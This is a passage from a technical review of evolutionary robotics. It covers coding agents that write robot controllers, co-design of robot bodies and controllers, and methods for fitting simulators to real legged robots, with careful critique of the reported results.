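The know-how transferred to the real robot, but the agent still had to write a program for it and fix that program through trial and error. The 20 attempts show how reliable each finished program was, but another debugging run might have produced a better or worse one, as the drawer task showed in simulation. Lu and colleagues don't describe any evolutionary search on the robot itself, so this experiment tests the library, not the search.

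In another experiment, GPT-6 Astra used the same type of robot to try to solve a Rubik's Cube. The agent looked at the cube's faces, got the moves from a standard solver and worked out how to make each turn with two grippers. It kept notes on what worked, and its weights did not change.

| Episode | Result | Total time | Completed turns | Time per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not solved | 50 min 54 s | 3 | 16 min 58 s |
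| 2 | Solved | 39 min | 5 | 7 min 48 s |
| 3 | Solved | 77 min 10 s | 25 | 3 min 5 s |

The time per turn fell, which suggests that the notes helped. But the total time also includes inspecting the cube and planning, and the third episode spread that time over many more turns, which also lowers the time per turn. Three episodes are too few to separate the two effects.

People still did much of the work in these experiments:

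- They built the robot station and supplied its vision, planning and motion functions.
- They chose which three simulated skills to test on the real robot.
- For the cube, they wrote general guidance that included likely failures.
- They scrambled the cube and reset the scene between episodes.

An evolved program can also be transferred to a real robot more directly. Sygkounas and colleagues took their best Tower of Hanoi program, kept its task logic and adjusted a few constants for the real arm in three calibration steps. The robot completed the puzzle in 9 of 10 trials. The program remeasured the cubes' positions before each move and retried bad placements, so it depended less on the simulator's exact physics.

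*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) runs the search directly on real robots. Coding agents first write the code that resets the scene, scores each attempt and stops the robot from leaving a safe area. People provide a few minutes of recorded successes and failures and give feedback until this code works, after which the agents can't change it. The agents then propose improvements to the controller, test them on the robot, read the results and try again. With several robots, each has its own agent, and the agents copy or merge changes that worked elsewhere, much like selection and crossover.

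Some of these agents wrote control programs, and others changed how a neural network learned. The review *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) therefore classes ENPIRE as a system that revises the training procedure while the tasks, safety limits and reset conditions stay fixed. On a pin-insertion task, the most useful change raised average success by 10.8 percentage points by keeping the RL controller closer to human demonstrations.

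Xiao and colleagues report 99% success on tasks such as inserting pins and cutting a zip tie, but they count a trial as successful if the robot succeeds within eight tries, so the 99% doesn't measure how often the first try works. If the tries were independent, a robot that succeeded on only 44% of them would reach 99% by this measure. The tries were not independent, because the robot could react to its last failure, and recovering from failure is useful in itself.

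Three coding agents all learned to push a T-shaped block into place in simulation, but two of them failed on the real robot. Going from one robot to eight cut the time for the block task only from about five hours to two, and the number of tokens needed for success grew faster than the number of robots. The grippers had a force limit, so a bad contact during unattended operation made them stall instead of breaking something.

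### Are evolved programs easier to inspect?

Most of these researchers say that a program is easier to understand than a neural network. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026), a coding agent rewrote a single controller after each trial, without a population, and reached 100%, 100% and 91% success on three simulated tasks. Because the controller is a program, such an agent can compare the code with images of a failure to find and correct a reversed sign in the formula that turns camera pixels into positions, whereas a similar mistake in a neural network could be spread over thousands of weights.

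A reviewer can also search a program for dangerous commands. In the simulated kitchen tasks that Xiao and colleagues used, one function turns off collision avoidance, which is sometimes necessary when the robot has to touch something. The reviewer can find every call to that function and check whether it makes sense.

However, code can be hard to read. The AutoRobotics-Zero program for the four-legged robot fits on half a page, but most of its lines look like "if s13 < s15: s5 = -0.920261 * s15". Kelly and colleagues call such programs interpretable, and a reader can trace what each line does, but working out why the robot keeps walking takes careful analysis. Programs written by language models have meaningful names and comments, which make them much easier to follow, as long as the comments match the code.

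Requiring programs to follow a stricter structure can make them less successful. Elmaaroufi and colleagues required each program to be a finite-state machine, which lists the robot's possible states and the rules for moving between them. This made programs easier to check, but success on Robosuite fell from 35% to 18% with the same language model, Qwen3.6-27B.

The larger problem is that the code is only part of the controller. RHO's best repository checks whether an object's measured size is plausible, compares the results of two vision models and plans a new grasp after a failure. A reader can follow this logic, but the vision and grasping functions it calls are neural networks, and the code doesn't show when they will mistake a shadow for a bowl. If both vision models make the same mistake, the comparison won't catch it. An engineer can work out from the code what the robot will do if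 its perception is right, but the perception still has to be tested like any other neural network.

The fixed set of functions has a similar trade-off. It makes programs shorter and easier to debug, and engineers can test each function separately, but Lu and colleagues note that it limits what the robot can do. If a task needs sensing or movement that the functions don't provide, the agent has to find an inefficient workaround or wait for a person to add a new function.

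## Evolving the body together with its controller

Co-design optimises a robot's body and controller together, because a controller can only make a robot do what its body allows. In one of ASPIRE's test tasks, a robot had to get a book under a shelf that was too low for its hand, and the winning programs found ways to do this with the hand as it was. A designer who could also change the robot might have made the hand thinner.

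### A search inside a search

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents*, a survey of more than a hundred studies, write co-design as two nested problems:

ω* = argmax over bodies ω of F(ω, π*), where π* = argmax over controllers π of F(ω, π)

The outer loop searches over bodies, the inner loop trains a controller for each, and F is the trained robot's fitness. The inner loop takes most of the computation. Even a small change to the body can make the old controller useless, so each new body usually needs its own training run.

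Some methods avoid the nesting. One treats decisions about the body as the first actions of an episode, so RL learns to design and control the robot in the same run. Another uses a differentiable simulator to calculate how a change to the body, such as a longer limb, would affect the result, then uses these gradients to adjust the body directly.

### An experiment with 4,000 bodies

Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021), in *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, ran the nested search on a large scale in simulation. Each body had a sphere for a head and fewer than ten cylindrical limbs with motorised hinges. Mutation could add or remove limbs, change their length or density, or alter the joints, but the left and right sides always matched. This allowed about 10¹⁸ different bodies. The search went as follows:

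1. Create 576 bodies and train a controller for each with PPO, for 5 million simulation steps.
2. Use the average reward at the end of training as the body's fitness.
3. Pick four bodies, choose the fittest as the parent, and mutate a copy of it.
4. Train a controller for the copy from scratch, add the copy to the population, and remove the oldest body.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the search has trained about 4,000 bodies.

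No processor had to wait for a whole generation to finish. With 1,152 processors training 288 bodies at a time, a run took less than 16 hours.

The researchers evolved bodies in three environments: flat ground, rough ground, and rough ground where the robot also had to push a box to a target. They then took the ten best bodies from each environment and trained new controllers for them on eight other tasks, such as climbing a slope or moving a ball. Bodies from the box-pushing environment did better than bodies from flat ground on seven of the eight tasks. Bodies from rough ground without a box beat those from flat ground on five of the six tasks that tested agility and stability, but not on the two that involved moving objects. When the researchers cut training to a fifth, the advantage of bodies from the harder environments grew on every task.

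This is one of the more relevant results for general-purpose robots because it suggests that a body can make many tasks easier to learn, including tasks that were not used to evolve it. But each task still needed its own controller, and nobody built physical versions of the bodies.

### The Baldwin effect

Gupta and colleagues also found that the best bodies in later generations needed less training to reach a fitness that only a quarter of the first population had exceeded. Children never inherited their parents' controllers, so this faster learning had to come from the bodies. The researchers attribute it to the bodies becoming more stable and using less energy, which made them easier to control.

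They call this a morphological Baldwin effect. More than a century ago, the psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested that behaviour animals first have to learn can gradually become instinctive, without parents passing on what they have learned. Learning takes time and energy, so natural selection favours animals that need less of it. The robots' fitness included no bonus for learning quickly, but fast learners had usually earned more reward by the time training stopped.

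*Gait-learning with morphologically evolving robots generated by L-system* (2021) reports that the speed robots gained through learning grew steadily over 30 generations, as the population shifted to large bodies with a few long limbs. This measures how much the robots improved, not how quickly they learned.

### Good bodies that learn slowly

If training stops early, the search can discard a body that would eventually have been the best. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning*, studied this with simulated soft robots, made of up to 25 blocks that could be rigid, soft or able to expand and contract. They approximated each robot's learning curve with

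f(C) = A · tanh(αC / 3000)

Here C is the number of training iterations, A is the performance the robot eventually approaches, and α is how quickly it gets there. Suppose one body has A = 6 and α = 5, and another has A = 10 and α = 1.2. After 1,000 iterations, a common stopping point in earlier work, the first scores 5.6 and the second 3.8. After 3,000, the first scores 6.0 and the second 8.3, so a search that stops at 1,000 keeps the body that performs worse after longer training.

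Among 250 of the best robots on a box-carrying task, final performance (A) and learning speed (α) had almost no correlation (0.05), so fast learners did not generally end up performing better. The survivors' average α rose over the generations when each body had 200 learning iterations, but stayed roughly level with 3,000. Song and colleagues conclude that the Baldwin effect in Gupta's experiment was an artefact of stopping learning too soon, and point out that the learning curves in that experiment were still rising when training ended.

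"Artefact" may be too strong a word, because Baldwin's argument already assumes that learning time is limited, as it is when training is capped. The soft-robot experiments show that evolution need not favour fast learners when training is long enough. However, Song and colleagues did not rerun Gupta's experiment with longer training, so they haven't shown how much of the effect would remain for robots with rigid limbs.

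Training every body for 3,000 iterations takes a lot of computation. Song and colleagues' method, AdaControl, starts with 500 and provisionally selects the survivors. If the survivors are learning more than 10% faster than the population average, it trains every body for another 100 iterations and selects again, up to a limit of 2,000. On the three tasks, AdaControl averaged between 584 and 1,064 iterations per body and found robots about as good as those from full training.

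In 2018, Nick Cheney and colleagues proposed innovation protection, which addresses the same problem by giving newly changed bodies extra chances to find a suitable controller before they compete on equal terms with established bodies.

Even full training doesn't show how much of the fitness is due to the body. *Beyond Task Reward* (Zhang, 2026) compared two simulated soft robots whose trained controllers earned almost the same reward, 10.58 and 10.60. When a simple rhythmic signal without any sensing replaced the controllers, the first robot scored 5.93 and the second 2.12. A different rhythmic signal reversed the order. A designer who prefers a body that depends less on its controller can therefore use this test only to compare bodies under a particular kind of simple controller.

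### Reusing what other robots have learned

Lamarckian inheritance can also reduce training by starting each new body with what its parent learned. This is difficult when the child has joints that its parent lacked.

de Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026), in *Integrating Sample Inheritance into Bayesian Optimization for Evolutionary Robotics*, gave each simulated modular robot only 30 trials to find good settings for its joints. In one version, the child received all of its parent's results as rough hints. In another, it spent five of its 30 trials retesting the parent's five best settings on its own body. Any joint that was new started with random settings. Retesting worked best, and the hints also beat starting from scratch. Inheritance mainly helped children that resembled their parents, so it does least for the unusual bodies that a search is most likely to discard.

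Robots can also learn from others besides their parents. In *Social Learning Strategies for Evolved Virtual Soft Robots* (de Bruin, Glette and colleagues, 2026), every block of a robot ran a copy of the same small network, so any robot's controller would fit any other body. Each new robot tried 50 controllers, starting with eight from the previous generation. This clearly beat learning from scratch with the same number of trials. It remained unclear which robots were best to learn from, but taking one controller from each of several robots seemed more reliable than taking several from one.

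The most radical way to reduce training is to train one controller for all bodies and keep updating it as they evolve. Song and colleagues warn that such a controller is biased towards the bodies it learned to drive first and works poorly on unfamiliar ones. A new design can then be rejected because of its controller, which is the problem that training a separate controller for each body was meant to solve.

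### The legged metamachines

Sam Kriegman's group at Northwestern University took co-designed robots outdoors. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025; published in PNAS in March 2026) describes machines built from identical modules. Each module is a leg that can also move by itself. It is 62 centimetres long when fully extended and has two rods joined by a sphere, which contains a battery, a circuit board and a motor. The motor turns the rods about a single axis, which is enough for one module to roll, turn and jump.

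A module has 18 docks where another can attach in any of three orientations. Two modules can form 435 different bodies, and five can form roughly 100 billion. The search for good ones worked like this:

1. Generate 500,000 random bodies and train a neural network to compress each one into eight numbers.
2. Choose a new set of eight numbers and decode it into a body.
3. Try 4,096 random starting poses with a simple rhythmic motor signal, and keep the most promising.
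4. Train a walking controller for that body with RL in simulation.
5. Use the average reward from the last tenth of training as the body's score, and let the score guide the next choice.

In Northwestern University's *Evolved robots are born to run and refuse to die* (2026), Kriegman describes the process as Darwinian mutation and selection. However, the paper uses Bayesian optimisation, as the damaged hexapod did to choose its next gait. This method predicts which bodies will do well instead of mutating the best ones, so the project is good evidence for nested co-design but weak evidence for evolutionary search.

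The team built three of the resulting designs, with three, four and five modules. People influenced the three-module design by restricting part of the search to tall, symmetrical bodies. On flat ground, the real robots ranked the same by speed as in simulation, with the three-module robot fastest and the five-module robot slowest. The metamachines also crossed sand, mud, grass, tree roots, gravel and bricks outdoors. All three designs could learn to right themselves after being flipped over and to turn in mid-air. A remote computer ran the controllers and sent commands over Wi-Fi 20 times a second, although the modules have enough computing power to run the controllers onboard.

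The physical damage tests used a different robot, a hand-designed quadruped with five modules. In simulation, the researchers trained separate controllers for the intact quadruped and for versions with one leg missing, both hind legs missing, and only one module left. They then trained a single network on recordings of all four, without telling it which modules were missing. They tested this network on the real quadruped after removing one hind leg, both hind legs, and all but one module. In each case, the network moved the robot further forward than the original walking controller did.

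This robot adjusts as it moves and doesn't have to try out stored gaits. However, the damage in the physical tests closely resembled the training cases, except for where the researchers cut the leg. They tested less familiar damage, such as a dead module that stayed attached, only in simulation. The physical results show that the controller and the modular construction can tolerate damage, but they don't show that the body search produced tougher robots.

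New Atlas' *AI-evolved adaptable robot is almost impossible to destroy* notes that the machines are slow and awkward and have no sensors for seeing their surroundings. It also repeats a claim that this is the first evolved robot to leave simulation, but Lipson and Pollack had printed evolved robots by 2000.

### Building whole generations

Few co-design projects build any robots, partly because building them takes so long. *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) lists only a handful of earlier projects that did. Its team built 135 small robots from brick-like parts in an estimated 240 hours, including repairs and testing. At that rate, the 4,000 bodies in one of Gupta's runs would take about 7,100 hours.

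The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, which British and Dutch universities began in 2018, tried to automate this work. A 3D printer made a plastic skeleton, and a robot arm attached ready-made parts such as wheels, joints, sensors and a head with a computer. New robots would then practise in a training area before the search evaluated them. The project planned to evolve a physical population alongside a simulated one, with parents from both. Machines that produce their own successors raise ethical concerns, but the immediate obstacles were mechanical, because the search had to avoid skeletons the printer couldn't make and parts the arm couldn't reach. Most of the project's evolution took place in simulation.

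According to de Bruin and colleagues, the project also kept an archive of learned controllers, but a new robot could inherit only from older robots with the same number of sensors and motors.

### Bodies designed by language models

Coding agents can now design robot bodies as well as write programs. In Nehme and colleagues' experiments, four agents designed small robots to cross obstacles such as a wall, a rope or a seesaw, and wrote a timed sequence of motor commands for each robot. They had 30 simulations per task. If they failed, they had another 30 with a custom printed part. They passed 98% of tasks at the easiest level, 70% at the middle level and 48% at the hardest.

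A genetic algorithm and random search passed none of the tasks with 30 simulations, and at most 20% of the easiest tasks with 300. Thirty simulations is very few for evolution, and these searches had to choose from thousands of loose parts, while Gupta's started with bodies made of working limbs. The comparison mainly shows that an agent's engineering knowledge can greatly reduce the number of trials needed.

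The first 15 designs that passed in simulation all failed on the real course. After an agent corrected the simulator using measurements and videos, 66% of the designs that passed in simulation also succeeded on the real course within three tries. The agents then watched videos of the failures at the two easier levels and redesigned the robots, which raised the success rate at those levels from 73% to 93%. Because the agents had already seen their designs fail on this course, the increase measures how well they repair a design, not how well they would do on a new course.

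Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision*, present a system called RoboForge and a robot called Gorilla. Language models designed Gorilla from a picture, a description of its tasks, and data on motors and assembly. The best design, from GPT-6 Astra, passed 15 of 23 checks on whether it could be built and would work, while designs from three older models passed four to six. People then corrected the remaining faults and 3D-printed the robot.

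RoboForge generates an example movement, trains a controller to follow it, and revises the movement or the reward if the result is poor, but it doesn't change the body. On 19 simulated tasks with four robots, 57 people rated its results 3.97 on average, compared with 3.60 when the movement stayed fixed and 2.10 for a method based on Eureka. The team also ran the learned behaviours on the real Gorilla robot, which shows that a body largely designed by a language model can work. However, neither the simulated nor the real results led to a better body.

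### A standard body or an optimal one

One objection to co-design is that a general-purpose robot needs a standard body more than an optimal one. If thousands of robots share a body, they can share controllers, demonstrations, spare parts and safety tests. Any change to the body could mean that some of these can no longer be shared. This matters especially for a VLA, which needs a lot of training data.

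RoboBuilder gives the objection some support. When each agent could design a different robot for each of the ten easiest obstacles, its robots crossed nine or ten of them, but when it had to design one robot for all ten, that robot crossed at most six. Optimising a body for one task can make it worse at others because tasks can require conflicting features. Here, the rope favoured a light body that could hang, while the wall required a long reach. Dividing the work among specialist agents raised the best result to seven in simulation.

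Somebody still has to choose the standard body, and co-design could help choose it. Gupta's results suggest that designers could evolve a body once, in a varied environment, for how easily it learns new tasks, and then keep it fixed. Manufacturers could instead standardise the parts, as in the metamachines, so that robots with different shapes still share motors, electronics and repair procedures.

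Both versions of the reply are plausible but largely untested. Gupta's bodies existed only in simulation, and the metamachines have been shown to move around but not to handle objects. A convincing test would compare an evolved body with a conventional one, such as a humanoid, on many real tasks, with equal training for both.

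## Matching the simulator to the real robot

Evolving a body or a controller in simulation is useful only if the result also works on the real robot. To deal with the reality gap, the difference between simulated and real behavior, a team can make the simulator more accurate or train controllers that tolerate its errors. Evolutionary search has been used for both.

### Where the gap comes from

Contact is hard to simulate. Most simulators reduce a foot's grip to a friction coefficient, the sideways force the foot can withstand before slipping divided by the force pressing it down, but grip on a real floor varies from one step to the next. Small simulation errors also grow over time. Dao and Fern (2026) point out in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* that a simulated and a real legged robot can soon move differently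 even under identical commands.

Motors are another cause of mismatch. Simulated motors usually deliver whatever torque the controller requests, up to a limit, while real motors fall short at high torque. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (Sobanbabu, He and colleagues, 2025) models the delivered torque as κ · tanh(τ/κ), where τ is the requested torque and κ depends on the motor. With κ = 20 newton-metres, a request for 5 yields 4.9, but a request for 20 yields only 15.2. In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) trained an ANYmal to run at about 4 metres per second in simulation, but the real robot reached only about 3 because its battery couldn't supply enough current.

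The feedback rule that turns target positions into torques also affects how well the simulator matches the robot. The rule has two settings, called gains. Stiffness determines how hard the motor pulls the joint towards its target, and damping resists movement. Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, found that high stiffness combined with heavy damping widened the gap between simulated and real motors. RL could learn with any of the gains they tried, as long as they retuned the RL algorithm's own settings, so designers who use RL can choose gains that transfer well.

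Commands also take time to arrive. Bjelonic and colleagues estimated a delay of 7.5 milliseconds on ANYmal. In that time, a joint moving at top speed turns 3.7 degrees.

Real sensors are noisy, while a controller in simulation can receive exact measurements. Controllers that use cameras must also handle lighting, textures and reflections that differ from the simulator's. DexSim2Real used CMA-ES to reduce this difference in appearance, but most work on fitting simulators for legged robots avoids the problem by using controllers without cameras.

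### Early answers from evolutionary robotics

In 1995, Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot in simulators with three levels of noise: none, about as much as the real robot had, and twice as much. The controllers transferred best when the noise was realistic. Evolution could produce movements that needed perfect precision when there was no noise, or movements that relied on the random disturbances when there was too much.

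Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux later gave transfer a score of its own. Their transferability approach works like this:

1. Run the candidates in simulation and score their performance.
2. Try a few of them on the real robot and measure how much their behaviour differs from the simulation.
3. Train a model on these measurements to predict the difference for candidates that have never run on the robot.
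4. Select candidates on the Pareto frontier of simulated performance and predicted transfer, vary them, and repeat.

About ten experiments on the physical robot were enough to get a wheeled robot to navigate and a four-legged robot to walk. However, the method does not correct the simulator's errors. If the simulator misrepresents all fast gaits, the search will avoid them all, including any that would have worked on the real robot.

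### Domain randomisation and its price

Domain randomisation extends Jakobi's idea from noise to the physics itself. Each simulated robot gets its own values ξ for friction, mass and so on, drawn from a range, and training maximises the average result:

J_DR(π) = E over ξ [ J(π, ξ) ]

The method needs no data from the real robot, but the designer has to choose a range that includes the real values.

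Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, tested randomised training on a real Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot. They trained one controller with a fixed friction coefficient of 1.0 and another with coefficients between 0.6 and 1.0. On wet vinyl, the first fell in 3 of 10 trials while walking forward and the second in none. If the two were equally likely to fall, all three falls would still happen to the first controller about one time in ten, so this is only mild evidence that varying the friction helped. Training on varied slopes made a clearer difference. A controller trained on flat ground without any randomisation fell in 9 of 10 trials across the side of an incline, while one trained on various slopes either crossed it or stopped partway. Naik and colleagues suggest that the second controller may have learned to stop to avoid the penalty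 for falling.

Stopping may be an example of the over-cautious behaviour that randomisation can cause. A controller that has to cope with a wide range of values may handle none of them well. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-legged robot for payloads of up to 20 kilograms and friction coefficients from 0.05 to 1.5. In simulation, it stayed up by crouching so deeply that it walked on its knees, which the researchers counted as a failure.

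Sobanbabu and colleagues found a similar drawback on a real Go2 carrying an extra 4.7 kilograms. Compared with a moderate range, wide randomisation increased the error by 75% on a forward jump and by 40% on a turning jump, but reduced it by 15% when the robot had to follow commands to tilt its body.

A controller can also estimate the current conditions from the robot's recent movements and adjust to them. In simulations by Dai and colleagues, such a controller, trained on the same wide range, completed 70% of its commands with a 15-kilogram payload and 95% on a slippery floor. It still tracked the commands less accurately than a controller adapted to the specific condition.

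### Fitting the simulator with CMA-ES

If a team measures its robot, it can randomise less. System identification adjusts the simulator until simulated and recorded movements agree. Bjelonic and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, call their version PACE. For a four-legged robot with 12 joints, it works as follows:

1. Hang the robot up with its legs free. Command all the joints to swing back and forth, slowly at first and then faster, and record their positions for at least 20 seconds.
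2. Choose the unknowns: inertia, damping, friction and position offset for each joint, and one delay for the whole robot. That makes 4 × 12 + 1 = 49 numbers.
3. Let CMA-ES propose values for them, and load a different set into each of 4,096 simulated robots.
4. Replay the recorded commands on all 4,096 robots at once.
5. Compute the error of each set, ℓ = (1/k) · Σ ‖q_real − q_sim‖², where q_real and q_sim are the real and simulated joint positions and the sum runs over k moments.
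6. Let CMA-ES move towards the sets with the smallest errors, and repeat until the error stops falling.
7. Train a walking controller with RL in the fitted simulator and run it on the robot.

The search takes 10 to 24 hours on one GPU. In step 7, training still randomises pushes, terrain and ground friction, but not the robot's own properties.

Each simulated joint follows the equation

I·q̈ + d·q̇ = P(q̂ − q + b) − D·q̇ + f

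up to the motor's torque limit. Here q is the joint's position, q̇ its speed, q̈ its acceleration and q̂ the commanded position. The search fits the inertia I, damping d, offset b and friction f. The gains P and D have to be known in advance, because doubling I, d, f, P and D together leaves the movement unchanged, and no recording of positions could tell the two versions apart.

Sobanbabu and colleagues compared CMA-ES with a gradient-based search for fitting a simulated Go2 to the real robot. The gradient-based fit predicted real movements about as badly as the unfitted model, while CMA-ES reduced the prediction errors by 5–13%. The gradient method used a different simulator, though, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

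Bjelonic and colleagues first checked PACE on a single motor, with and without known weights attached. The fitted inertia was within 2% of the calculated value without weights and within 15% with them. On Tytan, a complete robot, the fitted inertia at one hip was about four times higher than the motor alone would explain, which they attribute partly to errors in the design model of the thigh. A fitted value can therefore compensate for errors elsewhere in the simulator.

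Three controllers trained with the same reward were compared on ANYmal. The first, trained without a motor model, soon lost its balance, and a crane had to catch the robot. The second was trained with PACE, and the third with a neural network that ANYbotics had trained to imitate the robot's motors. In the air, PACE predicted the joints' movements more accurately than the network. On the ground, the two controllers did equally well, averaging about 0.85 metres per second when commanded to move at 1 metre per second. The main advantage of PACE is that it needs little data, about 20 seconds of joint positions, compared with about four minutes of torque measurements for the original version of the network.

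Tytan averaged 0.98 metres per second for the same command and covered 6.1 kilometres on one charge. A 4-kilogram robot called Minimal climbed 20 standard stairs in 46 seconds. The team also used PACE on ten other systems, including humanoids and robot hands, but the detailed measurements come from the three main robots. They report that ANYmal used 32% less energy per unit of weight and distance than in an earlier test. That test used an older model of ANYmal and a different controller, so better simulation explains only part of the saving.

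### Which movements to record and how to compare them

SPI-Active, the method of Sobanbabu and colleagues, fits the robot's mass, balance and motor strength while it moves on the ground. An ordinary walk may reveal little about some of these, so the method first makes a rough fit and then uses it to plan more informative movements. It looks for commands that minimise

tr(F⁻¹), where F = (1/σ²) · Σ JᵀJ

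J is how much the robot's next state changes when each parameter changes slightly, and σ is the noise. F is the Fisher information, and its inverse sets a lower limit on the uncertainty of the parameter estimates. CMA-ES both plans the commands and fits the parameters. An existing walking controller carries out the commands, because a controller trained only to explore could move erratically.

On the real Go2, SPI-Active reduced the error by 52% on the forward jump and 63% on the turning jump, compared with the unfitted simulator. Without the planned movements, the reductions were 40% and 36%. The team did not try the planned movements on its humanoid, where the basic fit reduced the error by 13%.

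*EASI*, by Dong, Fu and colleagues, replaces the formula for the error with a neural network called a discriminator, which learns to tell real movements from simulated ones. An evolution strategy tests 300 sets of parameters, gives the highest fitness to those whose movements the discriminator rates most real, and makes new sets from the best 150. Meanwhile, the discriminator keeps training on the new simulations. Using about 40 seconds of data from a real Go2, EASI fitted the joints' gains and the body's mass. The retrained controller followed speed commands better than one trained with wide randomisation. On a real cartpole, EASI reduced the average angle error by 37%. Dong and colleagues recommend collecting new data for each task, because a fit for one style of movement may not suit another.

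Comparing movements moment by moment requires the simulated robot to start in exactly the same state as the real one, which usually takes a motion-capture system. Dao and Fern avoid this requirement by ignoring the order of events. For each joint, they sort the real and simulated angles separately, then average the differences between the two lists. If the real angles are 10, 20 and 40 degrees and the simulated ones are 38, 12 and 20, the differences after sorting are 2, 0 and 2, an average of 1.3 degrees. They do the same for speeds and commands, which restores some of the lost timing information.

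In simulations with strong disturbances and badly synchronised recordings, the parameters fitted using this comparison were off by 19% on average. Moment-by-moment matching gave average errors of 38% with full information about the body and 86% with joint data alone.

Dao and Fern then tied a spring to one leg of a real Go2. Friction and inertia settings can't represent a spring, so they used CMA-ES to train a small neural network that adds a correction to that joint's torque. The data came from 64 four-second walks. Before the correction, the robot missed its target by up to about 2 metres on 4-metre walks and failed completely in one sideways direction. After retraining in the corrected simulator, it walked in every direction and missed by at most about half a metre. They also had an unmodified Go2 walk on its hind legs, and its worst forward drift fell from 1.2 metres to 0.2. They measured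 these distances by hand, to within about 5 centimetres.

A simpler correction sometimes works better than a more flexible one. In a simulated test where the two simulators differed only in six values for joint friction and inertia, fitting those values restored nearly all the lost performance, while the neural networks gave no benefit.

| Method | Real recording | What the search compares | What it adjusts |
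|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | Legs swinging in the air | Joint positions at each moment | Joint properties and delay |
| SPI-Active | Movements chosen to be informative | Body and joint movements over short clips | Mass, balance and motor strength |
| EASI | Ordinary walking | A discriminator's score for each step | Joint gains and body mass |
| Dao and Fern's method | Ordinary walking | The overall spread of positions, speeds and commands | A torque correction for each joint |

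### When a good fit misleads

A simulator can reproduce a recording with the wrong parameters. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sliding mass whose position changes at each step by θu − φv, where u is the applied force, v the speed, θ the response to force and φ the damping. If the speed is always half the force, θ = 1 and φ = 0.4 give a change of 0.8u, but so do θ = 1.2 and φ = 0.8. A longer recording of the same kind of movement wouldn't distinguish the two pairs. To do that, the robot has to push from rest, when damping has almost no effect, and then coast with no force applied, so that only damping affects the motion.

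Shin and colleagues therefore plan movements in which every parameter has, at some point, an effect that changes to the others can't reproduce. On a simulated Go2 with 50 unknown parameters, the average error was 7.3%, compared with 10.3% for movements chosen by SPI-Active and 11.2% for ordinary ones. The practical benefit over the other fits was small. A controller fell in 22% of trials when trained in the unfitted simulator, 2.6% when the simulator was fitted to ordinary movements, and 0.7% when it was fitted with the new method. On a real K1 humanoid, the new method improved predictions by 14%, compared with 12% for ordinary movements and 10% for SPI-Active. Shin and colleagues say the improvement in control was limited.

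Recordings made in the air contain no information about the ground, so a simulator can match them closely and still be wrong about a slippery floor. Bjelonic and colleagues therefore still randomise ground friction. Recordings made on the ground can also lead to a poor friction estimate. In a simulated test by Dai and colleagues, a CMA-ES fit to walking data put the friction coefficient at 0.89 when the true value was 0.25, and a controller trained with that estimate failed every time. The walking data came from one simulator and the fit used another, and differences in how the two compute contact may have contributed to the error.

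Dao and Fern's method needs a controller that already works reasonably well, because some failures leave no usable data. They tried it on Digit, a humanoid that fell whenever it had to walk backwards. They had no recordings of successful backward walking, and the fitted simulator did not reproduce the fall. Adding the falls to the data wouldn't have solved the problem, because a robot can fall in many ways and the search could match the falls with any change that makes the simulated robot fall.

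A good fit also goes out of date as joints wear and motors heat up. Bjelonic and colleagues name wear and heat as limitations but did not measure how quickly the fit worsens. They found that switching on a motor's built-in compensation software added apparent inertia equal to about half the motor's own, so a software change can also require a new fit.

### Adapting to conditions outside the range

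For the last stage of training, Dai and colleagues replaced the physics simulator with a neural network that predicts the robot's next state from its recent states and actions. This learned dynamics model can represent effects that the simulator's parameters can't. Their real robot, a two-legged TRON 1, weighs about 19 kilograms. They trained its first controller with payloads of up to 3 kilograms and friction coefficients of at least 0.4. They then tested the robot with a 15-kilogram payload and, separately, on an oiled plastic sheet.

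For each condition, they recorded about 30 minutes of movement using 20 versions of the controller from different stages of training. They fine-tuned the model on these recordings and retrained the controller inside it with PPO. The variety of controllers was important because, in simulation, a model trained on recordings from a single controller predicted steady walking for another controller that collapsed immediately. They therefore also subtracted reward wherever predictions from several versions of the model differed, and limited each walk predicted by the model to two seconds. With 20-second walks, success on the slippery floor fell from 94% to 13% in simulation, probably because prediction errors had accumulated.

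On the real robot, the original controller failed all five trials in each condition. The adapted controllers succeeded in four of five with the payload and five of five on oil. With so few trials, the true success rates are uncertain. Even a robot with a 55% success rate would succeed five times in a row about one time in 20. No other adaptation method was tested on the real robot. In simulation, the CMA-ES fit did almost as well as the learned model with the payload (96% compared with 97%), so the learned model's advantage in success rate came from the slippery floor.

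The retraining used only gradients, with no evolutionary search. It also required half an hour of data from the robot in each new condition, which the original controller couldn't handle. Dai and colleagues list safer data collection as future work.

### What counts as evidence of transfer

Direct transfer uses no data from the real robot before the test. Direct-transfer experiments by Naik and colleagues show that a simulator and a chosen range of conditions can be good enough for a particular task.

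Transfer after real-world tuning covers any case where measurements from the robot shaped the simulator, the controller or the choice between controllers. PACE is an example, although Bjelonic and colleagues call its transfer "zero-shot" because nobody adjusted the controller on the robot. They had already used 20 seconds of real data to tune the simulator. The Minitaur's 50 practice episodes, DrEureka's trials of 16 controllers and the table-tennis robot's rounds of play against people also count as tuning. Such results can be very useful, but they don't show that the original simulation would have been enough on its own.

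Learning only on hardware, as URSA did with five hours of data, involves no transfer from simulation. Such experiments show how quickly a robot can learn in the real world, but they don't test a simulator's accuracy.

A team that claims successful transfer should therefore report:

- the same performance measure in simulation and on the robot, under the same commands;
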